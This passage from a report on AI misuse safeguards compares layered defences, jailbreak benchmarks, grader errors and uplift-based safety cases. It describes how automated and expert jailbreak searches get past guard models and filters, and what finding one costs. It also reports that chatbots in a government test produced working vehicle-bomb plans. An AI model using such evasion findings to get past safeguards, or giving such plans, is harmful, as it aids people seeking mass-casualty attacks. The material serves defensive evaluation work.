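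- a token-anomaly check, which looks for odd strings of characters without using a model;
- two probes on the model's activations, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer;
- a refusal-priming prompt, a standing instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse;
- a perturbation aggregator, which gives the model four slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority of its responses;
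- a guard model, which is a classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both requests and answers.

Two simulated attackers tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and each repeated this three times. One was a search program that produced fluent prompts and tried a median of 720 per request. The other was a language model that wrote its own prompts and tried 24 per request. Both adapted to the safeguard they were attacking. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, that went unanswered.

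| Safeguard | Search program succeeds | Language model succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

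Only the guard model greatly reduced the search program's success rate. Without any safeguard, the rate was 74 percent, with an uncertainty interval of 69 to 79 percent. Five of the other six safeguards left the rate inside that interval, so there is no good evidence that they protected the model from the program. The sixth, the perturbation aggregator, helped a little.

The guard model did much worse against the language model than against the search program, even though the language model made about a thirtieth as many attempts. It flagged the search program's prompts as jailbreaks but classified many of the language model's prompts as harmless. The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the search program but cut the language model's success rate from 22 to 7 percent. A developer who tested only with the search program would have discarded the safeguard that worked best against the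 language model.

#### When the grader refuses

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful. This grader had its own refusal training, and it refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly where the search program had succeeded.

Recording these cases as safe because the grader never called them harmful would have made the weak safeguards look better than they were. It would have understated the search program's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for every safeguard except the guard model. The guard model's score would not have changed, because the model had blocked almost everything before it reached the grader.

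The researchers sent the 240 answers to a grader from another developer, which judged 167 harmful. One researcher also labelled 618 answers by hand, without knowing the automated verdicts, and judged 494 harmful, while the automated graders had judged 402 harmful. The sample contained mostly difficult cases and had a single human judge, but it suggests the published success rates may still be too low. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 74 and 3 percent, but they could easily matter for the smaller differences between the other safeguards.

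#### Measuring the overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared which of the 100 harmful requests each safeguard failed to stop after the search program had adapted to that safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On their own, those figures suggest that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

The researchers then ran the search program repeatedly against the model with no safeguard. The results of two runs correlated at 0.62 on average, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this baseline, which itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the researchers couldn't attribute the overlap to similarities between the safeguards. The difficulty of each request explained about 71 percent of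 the overlap.

Every safeguard was also given the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures correlated perfectly with each other and with those of an unprotected model. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786. Anyone who reports a correlation between two safeguards therefore needs to compare each with an unprotected model, since a perfect correlation may only mean that neither blocked anything.

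#### Putting the layers together

When the search program then attacked all seven layers together, it succeeded on 2.3 percent of attempts, compared with 3 percent against the guard model alone, a difference that chance could explain. The seven layers refused 83 percent of harmless requests, while the guard model alone refused 26 percent. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the seven layers refused 398.

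Without the guard model, the other six layers together let through 57 percent of attacks. The best of the six let through 65 percent on its own. From testing each layer separately, the researchers had calculated that the six together would let through only 47 percent. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

The separate tests also underestimated how many harmless requests the full stack would refuse. Of 100 such requests, 60 were refused by at least one layer on its own. The full stack refused 23 more because the layers affected one another. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

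The results were similar on Llama 2, a model of about the same size with stronger refusal training. The six layers without the guard model together let through 6.3 percent of attacks, compared with 5.3 percent for the best single layer and the 1.3 percent predicted from testing each layer separately. Developers therefore have to test attacks against the full stack to learn how well it works.

#### Better results against fixed attacks

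*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports more favourable results from combining safeguards. It evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defences, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, two freely available classifiers that check answers. The classifiers cut attack success by 67.0 and 70.8 percent separately and by 83.7 percent together. If the separate figures were the shares of attacks each classifier caught, and the two caught attacks independently, the pair would have achieved about 90 percent. Two recommended combinations, each using one defence to check the request and another to check the answer, cut attack success by 94.6 and 97.4 percent.

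These combinations also cut attack success on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by 92 to 100 percent. They blocked about 8 percent of harmless requests designed to test for excessive caution.

Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the defences. This probably explains much of the difference between their results and those of Alotaibi and Ahmed. The likelihood filter, for example, blocked every prompt from one older kind of attack and none of the search program's prompts. Luo and Han's figures are useful for judging protection against people who copy known jailbreaks, but less so against someone who studies a particular system and keeps trying.

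### Stopping the same easy requests

A safeguard layer can block many dangerous requests and still add almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64 percent, but the model would have refused most of those anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295, but it appears to have stopped more of the prompts that would have worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against treating a block rate as a measure of protection.

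An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose 90 percent of dangerous requests come from casual users and 10 percent from skilled attackers. Two classifiers each miss 1 percent of the casual requests and 91 percent of the skilled ones. Each then misses 10 percent overall:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

Even if the classifiers' misses are independent within each group, together they miss:

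0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

Together, the two classifiers miss 8.3 percent of dangerous requests, not the 1 percent that a developer would expect from their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.81. Nearly all the requests they miss come from skilled attackers, who still get through 83 percent of the time.

Stopping casual users may prevent most ordinary misuse, but someone capable of building a mass-casualty weapon is more likely to be a skilled attacker. A developer should therefore report how each layer performs on the attacks that got past the others, since an average over all dangerous requests mostly reflects the ones that are easy to block.

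### Layers that differ in kind

In the same example, a third classifier of the same type would reduce the overall miss rate only from 8.3 to 7.5 percent. If the developer instead added an identity check that stopped nine out of ten people who would otherwise get through, regardless of their skill at wording requests, the miss rate would fall to about 0.8 percent.

The main reason to combine model training, filters, access limits and monitoring is that a single method of attack is less likely to defeat them all. Refusal training and filters both depend on the content of a conversation, so wording that hides its purpose may defeat both. Access limits depend on who the user is, and account-level monitoring depends on the pattern of requests over time. An attacker who has found the right wording still has to get past the access limits and monitoring.

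*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. For a chatbot, independent authority could mean that the staff who suspend accounts don't need approval from the team that sells access. Otherwise one commercial decision could weaken several layers at once, much as the operators at Chernobyl weakened several of the plant's safeguards.

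Layers of different kinds can still fail together. A well-funded group may have some people who can write good jailbreaks and others who can obtain false documents or steal a login, so a group that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the others. The example with the identity check assumed that this doesn't happen. A developer should test the combined layers against a team with all of these skills, since separate tests by specialists would miss this problem.

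Extra layers also block more harmless requests when each layer can block a request by itself. Two filters that each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests will together block almost 2 percent if their mistakes are independent. Using diverse filters helps against attackers, but it also blocks more legitimate users because different filters block different people. Two-stage checks and account-level monitoring limit these wrongful blocks because neither has to refuse a user at the first sign of suspicion.

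### How much anyone knows about deployed systems

The best measurements of overlap come from conditions unlike those of a leading commercial model. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two small open models, with about 7 billion parameters each, using one set of harmful requests and two automated attackers. They did not test long conversations or attacks by human experts, and their harmful requests were not specifically about mass-casualty weapons. The exact correlations are unlikely to apply to a system such as Claude Fable 5. The finding that testing layers separately can mislead is more likely to apply, because any system whose layers affect one another could have the same problem.

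Their method also works worst on the strongest safeguards, where the answer matters most, because a safeguard that stops almost every attack leaves too few failures for researchers to tell whether another safeguard shares them. On Llama 2, the full stack let through none of 300 attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as finding no successful attack within their search budget, since a more persistent attacker might have found one.

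Luo and Han had similar trouble with the most advanced commercial models, because their attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs and left little to compare. They note that a company may tighten its filters on an account that keeps breaking the rules, so a tester's later results may not match the earlier ones. Large tests are expensive, and outsiders usually can't switch off one layer at a time to see what it contributes. Luo and Han suggest that researchers could work through developers' own testing programmes, if those programmes let researchers control the safeguards.

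*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made progress with layered safeguards, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate and some safeguards are less proven in the real world than others. Developers hold most of the evidence that could show how much each layer contributes, including records of which layer caught each serious attempt and which layers missed it. They could publish counts of these catches and misses by type of threat without revealing how any attack worked.

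## How resistance to severe misuse is tested

Outsiders can't inspect a developer's records of what its safeguards caught, so they attack the model themselves and usually publish the share of attacks that succeed, called the attack success rate. This rate is easy to calculate, but a vague answer counts the same as a usable one.

Suppose two models each comply with 10 of 100 requests about chemical weapons. Both have an attack success rate of 10 percent, but the first model's answers repeat information found in any encyclopaedia, while the second's are working procedures that give an attacker serious help.

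### What counts as a success

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sort the responses to jailbreaks into five categories:

- A rejective response refuses.
- An irrelevant response answers some other question, for example by discussing abuse on the internet when the request was about physical assault.
- An unhelpful response stays on the subject but leaves out the detail, such as a bomb recipe that says to collect the raw materials and assemble them carefully.
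- An incorrect response has plenty of detail that wouldn't work, such as a bomb made of paper clips and rubber bands.
- A successful response gives detailed, accurate guidance.

A grader that only looks for harmful content will tend to count irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect responses as successful attacks. Liu and colleagues compared a widely used grading method based on GPT-4 with their own reading of the responses and found that it overstated attack success by 27 percent on average. They worked with older and smaller models, so the error may be different for current ones. Graders can also miss successful attacks, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when theirs refused to judge some of the most harmful answers.

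### Grading the answers

A tester can learn more from the same attacks by grading each success. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on three small open models protected by the same published defence. They graded each harmful answer 0 if it only alluded to the harmful act, 1 if it described the act in general terms, and 2 ("actionable") if it contained specifics that someone could use.

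| Model | Requests that drew any harmful answer | Requests that drew an actionable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

On Llama and Qwen, only about a third of the requests that counted as successes produced anything actionable. Gemma had only one actionable case, which isn't enough to distinguish its rate from zero.

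Grading answers by severity also lets a tester check whether a defence is better at stopping the worst answers than milder ones. Suppose an unprotected model gives harmful answers to 90 of 100 requests, and 30 of those answers are actionable. If a defence cuts these figures to 30 and 10, it has stopped two thirds of the actionable answers and two thirds of the milder ones, so it is no better at preventing severe misuse than misuse in general. If the figures fell to 30 and 2 instead, the defence would be much better at stopping actionable answers. A developer that reserves its strongest protection for severe harm should want the second result, but a plain success rate, which counts all harmful answers equally, would be 30 percent in both cases.

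Precise instructions for forging a parking permit would get the top grade on a scale of how actionable answers are, even though the potential harm is mild. Testers need to consider both how much harm a request could lead to and how much the answer would help someone cause it. Most published scores combine the two or leave one out.

Accuracy is the hardest quality to grade, because the grader has to know whether the instructions would work. An AI grader may not know, and few research groups can safely test them. In its covert test of four chatbots, the Government Accountability Office asked a specialist. According to Cybernews' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok planned terrorist attacks in a GAO test*, two of the chatbots produced plans for a vehicle bomb, and a bomb squad commander confirmed that the devices would detonate. The other two produced plans, with some errors, to attack the electrical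 grid. A specialist's judgment is stronger evidence of danger than any automated score, but a specialist can read only a few answers, so this method can't be used to compare models across thousands of attacks.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI measured resistance in dollars, rather than in hours of human effort as Anthropic's contests did. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested flagship models from four developers in July 2026, looking for jailbreaks that would work across a whole subject.

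The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half were openly malicious. The testers also prepared 1,500 attacks from a catalogue of 67 techniques, most of them public. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) assembled the other 500.

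Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so Timm and colleagues discarded weak attacks early. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as universal for that domain if it worked on at least three quarters (54) of the 72.

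The standard for success was fairly strict. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complied, whether it addressed the question, and how many of the harmful details on a prepared checklist it contained. To count as a success, an answer had to score at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the checklist. A vague or irrelevant answer would usually fail, but nobody checked whether the details were correct.

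FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds up the universal jailbreaks from both searches:

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

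On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the attacks by expert red-teamers were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6 percent of the random attacks. But both kinds of attack succeeded most in the same domains, which suggests that the experts exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently and did not find new ones.

For the two weaker models, FAR.AI calculated the cost per universal jailbreak by dividing its spending on the random search by the number it found. It found 63 on Grok 4.5 at $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700. The cost per jailbreak is an average for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, so it is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

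Many of the jailbreaks might be variations on one idea, and a real attacker could stop after finding a single jailbreak. Timm and colleagues allowed for both in a second cost estimate of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Biology was an exception for Grok 4.5, since according to the technical report neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for the model in that domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, however, described the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain.

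#### Where the $14,200 comes from

The search for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found none, so Timm and colleagues could not calculate a cost per jailbreak. They instead asked how common universal jailbreaks could be if a search of this size had missed them all.

Suppose a fraction p of all possible attacks are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n randomly chosen attacks all fail is:

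**(1 − p)ⁿ**

For 1,000 attacks, the chance of finding no universal jailbreak falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. If more than 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal jailbreaks, the search would probably have found at least one. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. An attacker picking at random would therefore need at least about 333 attempts on average. Multiplying this minimum by the cost of testing each attempt gives the lower bound of $14,200.

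The bound depends on both how good the safeguards are and how much testing FAR.AI did. If the group had run 2,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled for the same models. The bound is also identical for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It therefore doesn't show which of the strongest models is harder to break, and the true cost for each could be far above $14,200.

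An attacker might also spend less than the bound, because it applies to an average. If 3 attacks in 1,000 worked, someone who tried 100 would have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one that worked.

#### Why finding none doesn't mean there are none

FAR.AI's techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3 percent of the combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be about 300,000 of them, and a random search of 1,000 would still have a 5 percent chance of missing them all. The expert's 500 attacks make such a miss less likely, but they were also a tiny sample of the possible combinations.

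Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. These take more resources to run but can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards. AI Frontiers reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a different method may find jailbreaks where one tester found none, although Timm and colleagues and AI Frontiers may have defined "universal" differently.

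Another reason for caution is that the automated grader misses many successful attacks. FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes, while wrongly flagging only 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that really worked on 90 percent of requests would score only about 69 percent, below the 75 percent FAR.AI requires to count it as universal. It would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach that threshold.

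The problem is worse in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67 percent. The miss rate can't be the same for every attack, since FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

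Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change how the models compare, because the grader's error rates were similar for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This argument is persuasive for the large gap between the weakest and strongest models. It is less so for the scores of zero, because the 200 hand-labelled answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no real successes, so they couldn't be used to measure how often the grader misses one.

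### Counting needless refusals too

All the requests in FAR.AI's test were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have tied for first place. In a separate check without jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every request before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked at least 80 percent of the biological and cyber requests but few requests in other domains, which the model generally declined itself. The check does not measure how many legitimate users each approach would block.

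Scale AI's *Fortress* tests whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It pairs each of 500 public prompts designed to get past safeguards with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. For example, one prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and its partner for a historical account of the crime. A model that blocks the whole subject scores poorly because it doesn't answer the harmless prompt.

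Each harmful prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. Three AI judges answer them, and the majority decides. An answer's risk score is the percentage of questions that get a yes, and a model's score is the average over all the harmful prompts. Scale AI reports this alongside the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused:

| Model | Average risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
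|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (06-05) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in this group, but it refused one harmless prompt in five. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused harmless prompts at nearly the same rate, yet Gemini's risk score was more than twice as high, so caution alone doesn't explain the differences. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of which developer is ahead now.

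An average risk score can also hide severe failures. A model that answers one harmful prompt in five completely and refuses the rest would score 20 out of 100, as would a model that includes a fifth of the dangerous details in every answer. The first might give someone a complete plan, while the second might never give anyone enough to act on. Testers could distinguish them by also publishing the share of answers that score above a high threshold, such as 80.

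Scale AI's harmful prompts cover weapons capable of mass casualties, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. A developer that put its best safeguards around weapons and weaker ones around fraud might get an unimpressive overall score even if its safeguards worked as intended. Anyone using the test to judge protection against severe harm therefore needs the results for each subject.

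### The same request with and without an attack

A high rate of unsafe answers may mean that jailbreaks work well against a model, or that it would have answered many of the requests anyway. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, separate these by testing each request twice, once as written and once inside a jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces tests for AI systems, calls the difference the resilience gap:

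**resilience gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack**

Maple and colleagues used 264 requests in eleven categories and reported results for eleven attacks on eight open models. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent under attack.

The gap varied widely between models. The three models with no more than 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights every model equally, the five larger models must have averaged close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack.

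A small gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers to plain and disguised requests could reflect real robustness. But the model might also fail to understand a disguised request, or refuse it because it looks like a jailbreak, without recognising what it asks for. In the last case, the model would block familiar attacks but could still answer the same dangerous question when asked plainly. A small gap is therefore good news only if the model also gave few unsafe answers to the plain requests.

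The categories range from defamation and intellectual property violations to indiscriminate weapons. Jailbreaks increased unsafe answers most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, so the overall gap understates how much they weakened protection in the categories closest to severe harm. Models rarely gave unsafe answers about indiscriminate weapons when asked directly, which suggests that a test without jailbreaks would have made the protection look stronger than it was.

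The AI graders also tended to label safe answers unsafe. Subtracting the rate of unsafe answers without an attack from the rate with one removes this error if it is equally common in both cases. If jailbreaks produce strange-looking answers that the graders misjudge more often, part of the difference comes from grading errors.

### One attempt or many

In late 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a model's chemical or biological safeguards will break within one attempt. Gray Swan has published this figure for 54 models, using both single-message attacks and longer conversations. The chance was 1.4 percent in chemistry for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 percent in chemistry and 6.2 percent in biology.

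These are low rates for one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the risk over n attempts would be:

**1 − (1 − chance per attempt)ⁿ**

If each attempt independently had a 1.4 percent chance of breaking the safeguard, the chance of at least one break would be about 13 percent after 10 attempts and 51 percent after 50. With a 5.7 percent chance per attempt, those figures would be about 44 percent and 95 percent.

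Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a request the model handles well may never succeed, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. The developer may also close the account before the fiftieth attempt. According to iAfrica, which summarised TechCrunch's report on the tracker, Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Testers should report results for several numbers of attempts, because two models with the same success rate on one attempt may differ greatly after 50.

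Gray Swan measures single breaks and FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### How capable a jailbroken model still is

A jailbroken model may answer less competently than usual, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's earlier tests. This has given developers another reason to hope that jailbreaks are less dangerous than their success rates imply.

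In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models at Anthropic. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five scientific tests, chosen mainly to stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result, to avoid underestimating what an attacker could get.

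Jailbreaks reduced the performance of more capable models less. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as it could use, lost 7.7 percent. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. The attack that the researchers consider the strongest against deployed classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2 percent.

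In a comparison of versions of the strongest attack, the ones that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce the model's score any further. Developers therefore can't assume that a better attack must do more damage to the model.

Even a small loss of accuracy from a jailbreak can matter in a long project. Suppose someone needs correct answers at ten steps and the model normally gets each one right 90 percent of the time. The chance of ten correct answers is about 35 percent. If the jailbreak reduced accuracy at each step by 7.7 percent, as with the stronger model, that chance would fall to about 16 percent. A reduction of 33.1 percent, as with the weaker model, would bring it below 1 percent. The loss would be a substantial safeguard for the weaker model, but for the stronger one it would only make success less likely, and an attacker who could check the answers and ask again would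 recover some of the difference.

The study overstates how well an attacker would do because it keeps the best of ten ways of asking, and an attacker without an answer key couldn't tell which was best. Multiple-choice questions may also understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance, because a model can recognise a correct option without being able to produce a whole procedure. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average.

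Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when they argue that it is safe to release. This seems right, since the loss was smallest for the most capable model, which could also do the most harm. The small loss also weakens one objection to FAR.AI's results, which is that Timm and colleagues did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate. If capable models lose little when jailbroken, a detailed and relevant answer is likely to be about as good as the model's ordinary work.

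## Estimating how much severe harm a safeguard prevents

The number of attacks a safeguard prevents depends not only on how hard it is to get past, but also on how many people want to carry out an attack, how long they would keep trying, and how much the model would help them. A developer may therefore know that its safeguard takes an expert 30 hours to get past, or that finding a jailbreak at random costs more than $14,200, and still not know how many attacks the safeguard will prevent.

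Engineers call an argument that brings such evidence together a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to help with severe misuse. For a stronger one, the developer has to show that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument for a stronger model from an imaginary developer. Clymer works at Redwood Research, and three of his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

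### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues consider people working alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A project counts as a serious attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. Specialists write a set of dangerous requests that such a person would probably make. Red teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them, and the developer records how many useful answers each red teamer has obtained after each hour of work.

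The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. It tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. Another team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team couldn't try.

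An uplift model turns these times into an estimate of risk. Experts first estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow with time spent, if the model had no safeguards. Safeguards delay that progress. Let r be the number of requests, Q the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) the time needed to get past the safeguards for all of them. Then:

**chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them**

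Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice asks for 10 a day. Without safeguards, collecting them takes 10 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 40, and someone willing to spend only three weeks will give up before finishing.

To calculate the annual risk, the developer averages the chance of success across people who would persist for different lengths of time, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage a successful attack would do. The uplift is this figure minus the risk if the model didn't exist.

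### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people make a serious attempt each year. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI and a 1 percent chance with an unrestricted model. Ten of them persist long enough to get past the safeguard. The other 90 get nothing useful from the model, so their chance stays at 0.1 percent.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successful attacks per year |
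|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 × 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Model without the safeguard | 100 × 1% | 1.0 |
| Model with the safeguard | 10 × 1% + 90 × 0.1% | 0.19 |

The unrestricted model adds 0.9 expected attacks per year, and the safeguarded model adds 0.09. The safeguard therefore removes 90 percent of the added risk. It does not prevent the 0.1 expected attacks per year that people would carry out without AI, which make up more than half of the remaining total.

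If N is the number of attempts, b the share of attempters who get past the safeguard, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of success without AI and with the unrestricted model, then:

**added risk = N × b × (p₁ − p₀)**

The safeguard removes a share 1 − b of the added risk, whatever the other numbers are. A developer can therefore claim a 90 percent reduction without knowing how many attackers there are, but it needs that number to tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose its threshold is 0.2 added attacks per year. In the example, 100 people a year make serious attempts and the remaining risk is 0.09, which is below the threshold. With 300 people, it would be 0.27 and the developer should not release the model, even though the red teamers' results would be the same.

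The developer has to choose this threshold itself, because the legal definitions of catastrophic risk specify how large a disaster must be but not how often a developer may expect to contribute to one.

#### After release

The estimate can go out of date quickly, because far more people look for jailbreaks once a model is public. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer keeps its red team working after release and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker might. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

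In the example, the added risk passes 0.2 once more than about 22 percent of attempters get past the safeguard. A universal jailbreak posted online could raise that share from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in a day. The attacks would take longer because novices would still have months of work to do. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time for a one-month response.

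They chose the one-month period arbitrarily, and the simulation used example settings. Their approach also works poorly for attacks that need only a few answers, because the harm may happen before the developer can react. They leave that problem open.

### What the estimate assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, but they think a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, the model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a capable AI model might lead more people to try, or let them do something they could never have done alone.

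The worked example depends most on the assumption that people who fail to get past the safeguard get no useful help. In practice, they may receive some answers before a ban, general guidance from a model trained to leave out details, or a reply from a fallback model. If this help raised their chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.19 to 0.37, and the safeguard would remove 70 percent of the added risk instead of 90 percent.

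Another assumption is that the people who get past the safeguard are no better at carrying out an attack than those who don't. Suppose the ten who get past it are the most capable and would each have a 5 percent chance of success with the model. The other 90 would then each need a chance of about 0.56 percent to keep the total without the safeguard at 1.0. With the safeguard, the expected number of attacks is 0.59, so the safeguard stops nine people out of ten but removes only 46 percent of the added risk.

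The estimate also covers only the developer's own model, so if blocked attackers switch to a less protected one, the number of attacks might hardly change.

### Measured and guessed inputs

Only some of the inputs to an uplift model come from measurement:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red teaming, with some extrapolation |
| Time lost to account bans | Testing, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
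| Chance of success with the unrestricted model | Expert estimate, informed by capability tests |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert estimate |
| Number of serious attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| How long attackers would persist | Expert estimate |
| Damage from a successful attack | Expert estimate |

The 10 percent in the example, and therefore the 90 percent reduction, is partly a guess. Red teamers can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how many would-be attackers would keep going that long.

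Experts can make such guesses more carefully by breaking an attack into stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose a novice has a 40 percent chance of making a workable plan and a 1 percent chance of then completing the laboratory work. The overall chance is 0.4 percent. Help with planning alone can't raise it above 1 percent, but help that raised the chance of completing the laboratory work to 10 percent would raise the overall chance to 4 percent. The uplift estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with laboratory work as well as planning.

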